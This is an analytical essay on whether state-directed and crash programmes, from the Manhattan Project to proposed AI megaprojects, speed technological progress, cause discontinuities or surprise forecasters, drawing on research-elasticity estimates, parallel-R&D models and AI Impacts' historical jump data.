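# State-directed investment and the pace and surprise of technological progress

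## What counts as a state-directed programme, a capability gain and a surprise

State-directed investment in technology is public money that a government concentrates on a technology it has chosen. Governments have funded the atomic bomb (the Manhattan Project of the Second World War), the Moon landings (the Apollo programme), Japan's Fifth Generation computers and China's chip and artificial intelligence (AI) industries this way. Any such effort is a *state-directed programme*, whether the government runs the work itself, buys it through contracts, or steers private firms towards it with subsidies and cheap credit. A *crash programme* is the most hurried kind, in which the government accepts high cost and waste to reach a fixed goal quickly. Economists, military planners and forecasters who have studied these programmes disagree about whether the money makes technology arrive sooner, how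 much of it is wasted, and whether outsiders see the results coming.

When a government announces that it will spend a very large sum on one technology, a forecaster who already has a date in mind for that technology must decide whether and how far to move the date, and whether to become less certain about it. An announcement can leave the central date unchanged and still make very early and very late dates more likely, because money can speed up the work or tie researchers to a design that fails.

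Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe six runs of an exercise at RAND, a US research organisation, in which players received simulated intelligence reports of a US$200 billion Chinese programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at least as able as a human across every kind of mental task) within 12 months. The players found that they had to judge whether the technical claims behind that timeline were true. Published forecasts give limited help with that judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, largely assumes that investment will continue on its present path, and it excludes comparisons of national strategies. Yet politicians are already weighing proposals of this kind. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, note that in November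 2024 a US congressional commission's top recommendation was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

### Three forms of state direction

The nearest established term is industrial policy. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, use it for government policies that explicitly aim to change the structure of economic activity for some public goal. They say its defining feature is that the government chooses to promote X and not Y, though it usually leaves the "not Y" unstated. State-directed programmes overlap with industrial policy, but they also include weapons laboratories, which are not built to restructure the economy. They exclude a research tax credit open to every firm, because the government has not chosen a technology.

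The state can direct the work in three ways:

- In a *government-run project* the state commands the researchers itself, as when the Manhattan Project gathered leading scientists at a remote government site.
- With *contracts and procurement* the state orders and buys what private firms develop, as the United States does with the F-35 stealth fighter.
- With *subsidies and credit for chosen sectors* the firms keep the decisions and the state changes their incentives, as the US CHIPS Act does for makers of semiconductors.

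*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop in which forecasters and policy experts estimated whether the US government would lead the building of a very advanced AI system. The organisers used a strict definition. The government had to decide whether and when to start or stop developing the model, and it also had to acquire the finished model. A law requiring a company to hand over a copy of its model would not meet this definition, because the government would not control development. A president's unused power to halt a training run for safety reasons would not meet it either if the company kept the finished model.

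The organisers then listed five routes that would pass the test: a government-led consortium, a single private contractor, a government laboratory, the nationalisation of a company midway, and legal compulsion. The list does not include subsidies. A forecaster who uses this test will find far fewer state programmes in the historical record than one who counts subsidised industries, and the two may well draw opposite lessons from that record.

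### Capability gains and the frontier

A *capability gain* is a measurable rise in the *frontier*, the best performance achieved anywhere at a given time. A country that builds what another country built five years earlier has therefore made no capability gain, however much the achievement matters to it and its neighbours. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) observe in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that a rival's acquisition of a powerful technology can shock the United States even when the United States had it first. Such an acquisition doesn't move the frontier, so it gives little reason to revise forecasts of the frontier.

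Any claim of a capability gain also depends on what one measures. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of historical technology trends, separates three kinds of measure. A "feature" is one good quality among many, such as the size of a ship. A "performance proxy" is closer to the purpose of the work, such as the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day. A "value proxy" approximates overall worth, such as the real price of books. A government with a fixed goal can greatly improve a feature while the value proxy hardly changes, which is one reason honest observers can disagree about whether a programme worked.

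### Years pulled forward, discontinuity and surprise

*Years pulled forward* means how much earlier a capability arrives than it would have in the *counterfactual*, the case without the programme. Berg and Ho, for example, estimate that merely pooling American AI computing resources under one organisation would move the growth of training runs "about a year counterfactually forward". Every figure for years pulled forward is an estimate, because nobody can observe when the capability would have arrived without the programme.

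A *discontinuity* is a single step that equals many years of progress at the previous rate. In an example from AI Impacts, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is from 10 to 100 years, large if it is 100 years or more, and robust if the new point clearly departs from the old trend.

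The least reliable part of this measure is the "previous rate". If the analyst decides that progress had recently sped up to ten units a year, the same step to 800 becomes a discontinuity of only 15 years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* acknowledges that its researchers use judgement to decide how to extend a trend.

*Surprise* is the gap between a named observer's forecast and the outcome, in either direction. Military writing uses the word more loosely. The National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter* reports that participants at a 2009 symposium found that "technology surprise" had no standard definition. Their sponsor, an office of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, listed four types: a rare scientific breakthrough, the revelation of a rival's secret progress, faster-than-expected progress in a known technology,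 and a new use for existing tools. A later committee kept this list in the National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) and described surprise in general as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. State programmes most directly affect secret progress and unexpected speed, since governments can hide work and fund it to go faster.

A definition of surprise has to specify who is surprised. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that decision-makers can be surprised even after experts have warned them, because the warning came too early or did not suit their plans. They also note that the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, shocked Americans because the Soviets had done it, since few had thought the feat impossible.

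Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament included both subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, well above the median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The experts were therefore less surprised than the superforecasters by the mathematics result but more surprised by the cost of hydrogen.

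An invented example shows how much the three measures can differ. In 2020 the best engine of a certain type scores 100 on a standard test, and the record has long risen by 6 points a year. Buyers need a score of 172, which the old trend would reach in 2032. A government programme raises the pace to 8 points a year, so the engine arrives in 2029, three years earlier. The record still rises without a jump. Each year's gain equals one and a third years of progress at the old rate, which is a discontinuity of about four months by AI Impacts' method, far below the ten-year threshold.

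Specialists who knew the budget and the laboratories had forecast 2029 from the start, so they are not surprised. Foreign analysts, who thought the country's engineers backward, had forecast 2037, so for them the engine comes eight years early. If the minister had promised the engine for 2026 and the specialists had believed him, its arrival in 2029 would have been three years late by their forecast, but still three years sooner than without the programme.

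A programme can also produce a large discontinuity while barely speeding up progress, as when a state laboratory makes a leap only weeks before a private firm would have made it. If the laboratory had published its plans, the leap may not surprise anyone.

### Efficiency loss and the two senses of diffusion

A programme's speed does not show how much it cost. *Efficiency loss* is what a society gives up when a programme uses more money, people or materials than the result required, or draws them away from better uses. Some of the loss arises inside the programme, for instance when a government in a hurry pays for several competing designs at once and discards all but one. The rest arises outside it, when the programme bids up the pay of scarce engineers or displaces private spending, which economists call *crowding out*.

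Juhász and colleagues show how a programme can hit its target and still fail this test. If a government boosts investment in steel when private markets are neglecting pharmaceuticals, they call its policy "effective but inefficient". They also caution against judging a government by single failures. The US Department of Energy guaranteed loans to Solyndra, a solar cell maker that failed, and to Tesla, which the guarantee helped to survive. A government that never backs a failing company is probably taking too little risk, so they would judge it by whether it can withdraw support from the companies that fail.

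*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology, and the word covers two processes that a forecaster should keep separate. One is the spread from first users into the wider economy, which can take generations. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that almost 70 years passed after Edison's light bulb before most American households had electric light. Governments can target this spread directly. In discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), panellists contrasted American firms, which often stress frontier breakthroughs, with China's "AI Plus" strategy, which gives more weight to spreading AI through existing industries.

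The other process is the spread to rival countries, which determines how long a lead lasts. Anthropic, an American AI developer with a commercial interest in the matter, has argued that tighter controls on chips and on the copying of models might give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. A state whose programme reaches the frontier first may therefore gain a fairly short lead, or a long one that its own industries are slow to use.

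### Why famous successes mislead

The counterfactual is the hardest part to establish in practice, because governments do not choose technologies at random. If ministers back industries that were about to grow anyway, the money will seem to have caused the growth. If they back lagging industries, a helpful policy can look useless. Juhász and colleagues show that simple correlations cannot distinguish a government that is promoting development from one that is rewarding its friends, since both can produce the same pattern in the data.

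Selective memory also distorts comparisons. People compare new programmes with the Manhattan Project and Apollo because those two reached their goals. AI Impacts warns of a similar selection effect in its own work. It looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share of trends with jumps in its collection is a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

In their 2020 paper *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas argue that a large engineering push will probably work for AGI at some stage, because the most comparable projects, including the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, all succeeded that way. Their list includes only completed projects, although a footnote mentions an American military programme that spent about $100 million a year on machine intelligence from 1983 to 1993 and, in their judgement, started too soon.

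A better starting point is a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases, including failures, that supplies a starting probability for the new one. That probability can depend heavily on which class is chosen. For the workshop on the US government's role in AI, the organisers sorted 35 American innovations into five classes and found that the government had led 78% of the megaprojects and 23% of the past AI developments. These figures cover only innovations that did appear, so a forecaster cannot use them to estimate how often a government tries and fails.

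### Two expectations of concentrated money

Those who expect concentrated public money to speed progress point to work that private firms leave undone. A firm that makes a discovery seldom keeps all the benefit, so firms spend too little on discovery. Some products are also profitable only if suppliers and customers invest at the same time, and a government can get them to commit together. When scientists understand the remaining problems well enough to divide them up, a stage that Levin and Maas call the *runway*, a state can pay for work on all of them at once. A forecaster persuaded by these arguments should expect capability gains sooner.

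Sceptics argue that officials rarely know which technologies private investors have wrongly neglected, and that firms lobby to be chosen. They also doubt that the people running a planned programme can notice what they did not plan for. The 2026 National Academies committee, writing about the US Army, observed that large organisations set projects and budgets years ahead, and that the more firmly an organisation holds to predictability, the more surprise disrupts it. A ministry that has committed its money and its best engineers to one design may finish on schedule while the breakthrough happens elsewhere. A forecaster persuaded by this should widen the range around the forecast date but leave the date itself roughly where it was, or move it later if the programme takes scarce people from more promising work.

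## When extra money speeds up research, in theory

One forecaster may be right to move the expected date and another to only widen the range of dates, if they are considering different stages of the same technology. Extra money can do little before the technology reaches the runway, but a bigger budget can shorten the work a good deal after that. Even then, progress usually rises by less than spending does.

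### Surface area and the runway

Levin and Maas use the term *surface area* for how easily many researchers can work on a problem at once. A problem with a small surface area needs a series of theoretical breakthroughs, each dependent on the last, so hiring a thousand more PhDs barely speeds up the work. A problem with a large surface area consists of well-defined sub-problems that teams can solve at the same time. The runway begins when the surface area is large enough for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to solve the problem within several years. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American GDP, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy.

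Their main example is the atomic bomb. They argue that the US government could have spent 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because officials would not have known what to buy. By 1942 they could list tasks such as enrichment and metallurgy. The argument is convincing about the 1935 deadline, since chemists did not recognise that uranium atoms could split until the end of 1938. But generous funding from 1932 might still have brought that discovery forward, and the bomb with it, even though the programme would have missed its target by years.

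For AGI, Levin and Maas considered three scenarios. The field may still need basic research to reach a runway, which they thought most likely in 2020. It may already be on one, if existing methods need only more computing power and data. Or there may never be a runway, because a single cheap discovery will suddenly make existing systems far more capable. A state sprint that starts before the field reaches the runway wastes most of its money. On the runway, a government that spent aggressively could reach AGI well ahead of a private company. If there is no runway, a sprint hardly changes the date, and AGI surprises almost everyone either way.

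The forecaster therefore needs to know whether anyone can recognise a runway in advance. Levin and Maas propose six signs:

- experts can list the sub-problems whose solution would complete the work;
- they can estimate how performance grows with money, data and equipment;
- progress depends more on equipment than on rare insight;
- each bottleneck has several possible ways round it;
- experiments give quick results;
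- well-informed companies and governments begin to act as if the goal were close.

Private spending, part of the last sign, has changed the most. In 2020 Levin and Maas treated the modest spending on AI as evidence against a runway. No AI laboratory had secured multibillion-dollar annual funding, and the computing for GPT-3, then the most striking language model, cost an estimated $12 million. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for that year, roughly nine times the $80 billion yardstick. By Levin and Maas's reasoning, that is a strong signal of a runway. But much of the money pays for data centres that serve customers, so it is better evidence that companies expect to sell AI than that any of them sees a clear route to AGI.

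The spending also undermines their definition of a sprint as a project 10 to 100 times larger than existing ones and beyond the means of private firms. Ten times the four companies' combined plans would be more than $7 trillion a year. A government entering AI now would mostly redirect a very large private effort or add a fraction to it.

Researchers can also estimate how AI performance grows with resources better than they could in 2020, but large gaps remain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that better algorithms cut the computing time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 system, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The biggest unknowns they list include how fast algorithms improve inside the leading companies and how those companies divide their research budgets.

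None of the six signs can confirm a runway beforehand. Levin and Maas admit that nobody could establish in advance that AGI has no runway, and they did not check which signs were present when past programmes, successful and failed, were launched. The managers of the premature American machine intelligence programme believed they were on a runway. Levin and Maas suggest that a warning would be worth heeding even if nine sprints in ten were premature. If that ratio were accurate, a forecaster would give a newly announced sprint only a one-in-ten chance of greatly shortening the work.

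### Several routes at once

Researchers may not know in advance which route will reach their goal. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts that the US authorities first backed five ways of making material for the atomic bomb, and that the perceived ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Funding several competing solutions at once is called the *parallel paths* strategy. If a government funds three independent routes to one goal, each with a 40% chance of working, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78%.

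Richard Nelson, an economist at RAND, showed in 1961 that such hedging can even save money. In his example, which Scherer retells, an air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The tests show whether the design is easy or difficult to develop. An easy design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a difficult one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being easy. The air force develops an easy design if it finds one and a difficult one otherwise.

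| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two prototypes at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three prototypes at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

A second prototype costs $10 million but cuts the chance of having to finish a difficult design from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million on average. A third saves only $7.2 million, less than it costs, so it is worth building only if the air force values finishing sooner. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost $1 million, which made three prototypes the best choice.

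Scherer objects that Nelson left out the strategy in the last row, in which the air force builds a second prototype only after the first has disappointed. It is the cheapest strategy and the slowest. Building three prototypes at once costs about $10 million more than building them in turn and saves about 19 months. Crash programmes usually make the same trade-off between money and time. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, rejected the idea of such a trade-off and insisted to Scherer and others that the quickest way to develop a weapon was also the cheapest.

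Parallel paths also make an early date more likely. With one prototype, the fighter has a 40% chance of arriving in 40 months and a 60% chance of taking 70. With three prototypes, the chance of the early date rises to 78%. An analyst who learns that a rival has started three designs should therefore give the late date much less weight, even without knowing which design will win.

The conditions for this are fairly strict. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, found the strategy most clearly worthwhile when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. The routes must also be independent. Suppose all three rest on one theory with a 50% chance of being right, and each has an 80% chance of working if the theory is right. Each route still has a 40% chance, but the chance that at least one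 works is now just under 50%. Before a runway exists, the main doubts tend to be shared in this way, so extra routes do little to remove them.

### The research production function

Nelson's fighter was one project with a fixed goal. To describe a whole field, economists use a *research production function*, a formula that links the pace of progress to the effort that goes into it. Its simplest form is

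pace = θ × effort^λ

where θ is a constant and λ, the *research elasticity*, is the percentage rise in pace that follows from a 1% rise in effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by only 41%. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains, parallel efforts duplicate one another when λ is below 1.

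Suppose a state triples the effort in one field for three years, and effort then returns to normal. The programme uses nine years' worth of normal effort in three.

| λ | Pace compared with normal | Progress made in three years | Years pulled forward | Effort wasted, in years of normal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 times | 9.0 years' worth | 6.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 5.2 years' worth | 2.2 | 3.8 |
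| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 3.9 years' worth | 0.9 | 5.1 |

The last column shows how much effort the field would have saved by making the same progress at its normal pace. A programme with a λ of 0.25 still moves faster than the old trend, but more than half of its spending produces no extra progress.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses a fuller version that goes back to the economist Charles Jones. It adds a second exponent, β, for how much harder each advance makes the next. This growing difficulty slows research both with and without the programme, so β doesn't change the years pulled forward in the table, as long as effort would otherwise have stayed level.

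Extra money speeds up research less when effort would have grown anyway. Suppose private firms would have doubled their research effort every year, and a state programme keeps total effort at three times that rising level for three years. With λ at 0.5, the programme brings progress forward by about 1.1 years, half the figure in the table, because the firms would soon have been achieving in one year what had once taken them several. A sum that would have transformed a neglected field can therefore bring progress forward by only months in a fast-growing one.

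### How large λ is

Published values of λ vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the results of many earlier studies and found an average of around 0.2, with some sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour certain results. At 0.2, tripling effort for three years pulls progress forward by about nine months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a λ of 0.75 from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, which would increase the gain to almost four years. But Bloom's team assumed that value rather than measuring it.

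Better estimates of λ are hard to get because research effort and technology usually grow together. Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate λ from US total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) and the number of American researchers. The two series rose so closely together that 67 years of data held about as much information on λ as three independent observations would. The best fit was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so they could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had made no difference.

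They had more success with Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers improve. They measured effort by the number of tests the project ran each day, and progress by the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given playing strength. Their estimate of λ was 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. At that value, the tripled programme would gain about 1.6 years. Here the estimate could be biased in either direction, because volunteers may run more tests when improvement looks likely.

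Estimates for AI research are weaker still. Erdil and colleagues got a median λ of 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90% range from 0.3 to 6, and 1.5 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with a similar range. They started each calculation from a median guess of 1 and had only one data point to revise it with, so the medians deserve little weight. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a λ for software research of 0.4 to set one parameter and 0.14 to set the next. For the tripled programme, those values imply gains of about 1.7 years and half a year.

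Researchers have had more success estimating the ratio of λ to β, which describes how fast a technology grows in the long run as effort grows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites an estimate of about 0.95 for this ratio at OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. The uncertainty is still large, and the ranges in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* for three kinds of AI software fall on both sides of 1. Forecasters also can't use the ratio alone to predict the effect of a short burst of money. With effort otherwise level, that effect depends only on λ, and a λ of 0.2 or 0.9 can fit the same ratio if β differs to match.

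AI could eventually change the calculation by doing part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that AI progress would begin to speed itself up, without any growth in human labour or computing power, if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising. Above the threshold, a one-year lead would become an ever wider gap in capability as both sides advanced. They stress how uncertain the data and the model are.

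### Why the pace lags behind the money

Even without duplicated work, λ falls below 1 because some steps have to happen in order, such as a safety trial that takes two years however many doctors run it. Suppose half of a six-year project consists of such steps. Tripling the staff can at best cut the other three years to one, so the project takes four years, rather than the two it would take if λ were 1. The pace rises by half, which corresponds to a λ of 0.37, and no budget could bring the project below three years. Managers can start a later step before the earlier one has finished, as Scherer notes, but then they lack some of what the earlier step would have taught them.

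A shortage of equipment can slow research in the same way. AI developers test ideas by running experiments that resemble their largest models, and each experiment takes more computing power as those models grow. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures the supply of these experiments by dividing the computing power set aside for research by the amount that one full-scale training run uses. If a programme hires thousands of researchers without raising that ratio, each can run fewer experiments. Researchers can ease the shortage by running smaller experiments, as long as the results still hold at full scale.

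Organisations also need time to learn how to use more people. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers a case where automated research grows faster than the methods for coordinating it, so the extra effort speeds up progress less than simple models predict. The same should apply to a ministry that triples a field's budget in a year. Most estimates of λ come from periods of gradual growth, so they probably overstate how much a sudden programme would speed up research.

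In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) argues that much of any new government research money ends up as higher wages for existing researchers, because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of qualified people changes little in response to pay, at least in the short run. Using US survey data, he found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high.

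If a programme's budget triples while pay rises by half, it can only double its research effort. With λ at 0.5, it then brings progress forward by about 1.2 years, compared with 2.2 years if pay had not risen. A forecaster who puts announced budgets into the formula without adjusting for higher pay will expect results too early.

Higher wages also hurt firms that receive no public money, and this form of crowding out concerned Goolsbee most. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a commentary on his work, quotes his example of computer manufacturers that have to pay electrical engineers more because the government is hiring them too. Civil and mining engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not share in the pay rises. Large companies can also raise their rivals' wage costs, and *Defensive Hiring* argues that established American firms recruit researchers partly to make them more expensive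 for newcomers. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, favours training more scientists before paying more for them. That takes years, so it suits a long programme better than a short, urgent one.

### Catching up and exploring

The argument so far assumes that officials know which field deserves the money. Carl Benedikt Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, doubts that they can know this when the technology is new. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that a central planner's chief difficulty is gathering knowledge scattered among the people on the spot, and that more computing power would not remove it. A ministry can copy a steel industry because the best methods are already known and it can compare its factories with foreign ones. It has no such benchmark for a technology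 nobody has built, and it cannot tell whether a failed attempt is worth pursuing further.

Frey therefore expects central direction to work when a country is catching up and to fail at the technological frontier. He writes that Japan's closely coordinated firms refined Western products so well that by 1980 its car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, but that the firms fell behind when computing shifted from hardware to software. French planners, who set targets to coordinate investment, coped with gradual change, but rapid change overwhelmed them. Soviet officials tried and failed to build their own Silicon Valley by command. In the United States, antitrust cases forced IBM to sell software separately from its machines and broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T, which let many small firms try ideas that no planner would have chosen.

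These cases compare whole economies, which differed in much more than planning. Frey's own opening example is also a problem for the theory, because the Soviet Union was working at the frontier when it put the first satellite and the first man into space under central direction. The goal was clear and success was easy to verify, which suggests that being at the frontier matters less than whether anyone can specify the task. Levin and Maas's concept of a runway makes nearly the same distinction.

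Frey's evidence on AI is also out of date. He pointed out that language models had grown 10,000-fold in scale between 2019 and 2024 and still scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of reasoning. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original version. Developers had also added new training methods by then, so the score does not prove that scale alone was enough. But it does show how quickly an informed judgement that an approach is a dead end can turn out to be wrong. A ministry choosing between approaches would have had to make the same judgement with public money.

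Governments can partly answer Hayek by funding rivals and letting them compete. The US military paid for competing fighters, bombers and missiles, Scherer notes, and had two full-scale prototypes built before choosing the design that became the F-22. Funders also seem to give up some control over method when they know less. In a survey of the economics of invention, Nelson (1959) observed that research projects seeking greater advances generally had looser controls.

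Funding rival teams works only if the state can tell which one has won. In Nelson's example, a test flight showed this. Computing in the 1970s had no equivalent test. Eminent observers expected whoever perfected the hardware to win, so a government contest judged on hardware would have passed over the software start-ups that came to lead the industry. Funding rivals also doesn't ease a shortage of staff, because the competing teams bid for the same engineers.

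## How often technologies have jumped, and who paid

If concentrated public money makes technology advance abruptly, the largest jumps on record should tend to follow state programmes. The jumps collected by AI Impacts allow a rough check. Its researchers gathered about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, found historical data for some of them, and looked for records far above the earlier trend. They were studying how likely AI is to jump, not public spending, but their case histories include the sponsors of most of the largest jumps.

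### Turning a record into years of progress

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the previous rate of progress as the average yearly pace over the trend that preceded a new record. For each record, a researcher decides when that trend began and whether it looked more like a straight line or steady percentage growth.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, are a simple example. Physicists discovered the first one in 1911, and it worked only below about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record had risen to 35 kelvin, an average gain of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic reached 93 kelvin. The extra 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years at the old pace. Subtracting the one year that had passed gives the 140-year jump in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*.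 The jump counts as both large (100 years or more) and robust (a clear break with the old trend).

When growth looks exponential, AI Impacts counts doublings instead of fixed steps. Its *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of each. The figure rose from 0.5 for gunpowder, around the year 800, to 1.85 for the best explosive of 1942, so it doubled about every 600 years. The figure for the Fat Man bomb of 1945 was about 4,500, a little over 11 doublings higher, or roughly 7,000 years of progress at the old pace. Under other assumptions about the trend, AI Impacts still got more than 3,000 years.

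This way of measuring makes jumps look enormous in slow fields. One doubling in explosives counts as 600 years of progress, but in a technology that doubles every year it counts as only one year. A measure of AI that doubled yearly would have to improve about a thousandfold at once to count as even a ten-year jump. A rapidly improving field can therefore shock people without producing a jump that AI Impacts would count.

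The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to measure it. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts estimates that it was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing by a steady percentage each year. But a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards infinity at a fixed date, fits warships of the period better. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

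### Ten events, fourteen jumps

AI Impacts (2015) checked 38 measures and found 88 jumps of ten years or more in 20 of them. Fifteen measures had at least one large jump, and 12 had at least one that was both large and robust.

The summary of the results gives ten events behind the large robust jumps, but the results table has 14 such jumps because one event can break records on several measures. The Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt produced three jumps, on three ways of listing the tallest structures. The *Great Eastern* produced two, in tonnage and displacement, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight produced two, in passenger speed and military payload speed. The other seven events produced one each. The number of events is the more meaningful count, since anyone can define more measures of nearly the same thing.

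In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found that the measures in this collection averaged 0.001 large robust jumps each per year, or about a 1% chance per decade. About 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, and they accounted for 14% of all the progress. The yearly rate is hard to apply to a modern technology, because some of the trends include many centuries of slow progress and most of the jumps came after 1800. Better records may explain part of that concentration.

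Eleven of 16 product features, such as the size of a ship, had a large jump, but none of the six measures closer to a product's main purpose did.

A jump may also start a faster trend. Grace found a sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump, though she warns that this was a quick count. After 1986 the superconducting temperature record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. But the faster pace may not last. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, the record without extreme pressure then stood for more than 30 years. Lasers, according to AI Impacts, raised the brightness of artificial light ten-billionfold in 16 years, after which it did not rise for 19 years.

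### Who paid for the ten events

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State** | | | |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | German military |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight | About 7,000 | US government |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 | Soviet government |
| **Private** | | | |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Apparently commercial, for passengers to the Far East |
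| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cyrus Field and other investors, with a Royal Navy ship to lay cable |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Field and private companies |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and payloads | 351 | Competitors for a newspaper prize, in a converted bomber |
| **Sponsor not identified by AI Impacts** | | | |
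| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | About 8,500 | |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 132 | |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | Temperature | 140 | |

The state clearly paid for three of the ten events, and for six if all three unidentified sponsors were public. A royal pyramid and a bridge between two American states probably did use public resources. Private sponsors clearly led at least three events, including the two telegraph cables, which were bigger jumps than the R-7, so a very large jump does not require a state programme. The private cases were not purely private, though, since a navy helped with the first cable and military demand had presumably paid for much of the bomber's development.

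A sponsor's presence also does not show that its money caused the jump. The nuclear jump was so large because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. A smaller or slower bomb project would probably have produced almost the same jump later. The 7,000-year figure therefore measures how different the new weapon was, not how many years sooner it arrived because of the Manhattan Project.

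The prospect of a jump may even have attracted the money. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes an odd coincidence, that explosives improved very slowly until America spent a huge sum and then improved enormously. It suggests that the leap could be seen in advance, and that nobody would pay for the bomb in small yearly instalments once it was clear that only a huge sum would do. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* adds that officials judged the bomb worth a significant share of GDP as soon as they seriously considered it. Grace still lists the massive investment among the possible causes of the jump, alongside the new physics, the late discovery that a bomb was possible, and the minimum amount of material that a chain reaction requires.

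The bomb was much less impressive on cost. By the end of 1946 the United States had built nine bombs, each equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT. AI Impacts estimates that, with the whole cost of the Manhattan Project spread over them, each ton of explosive power cost about $111,000 in 2014 dollars. One further bomb cost about $16,800 per ton. Ordinary TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. This rough comparison slightly favours TNT, because its price leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional weapon. Even so, the programme that made one of the largest jumps in the collection brought no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The price took much longer to fall, and American plans from 2013 imply something like $400 a ton.

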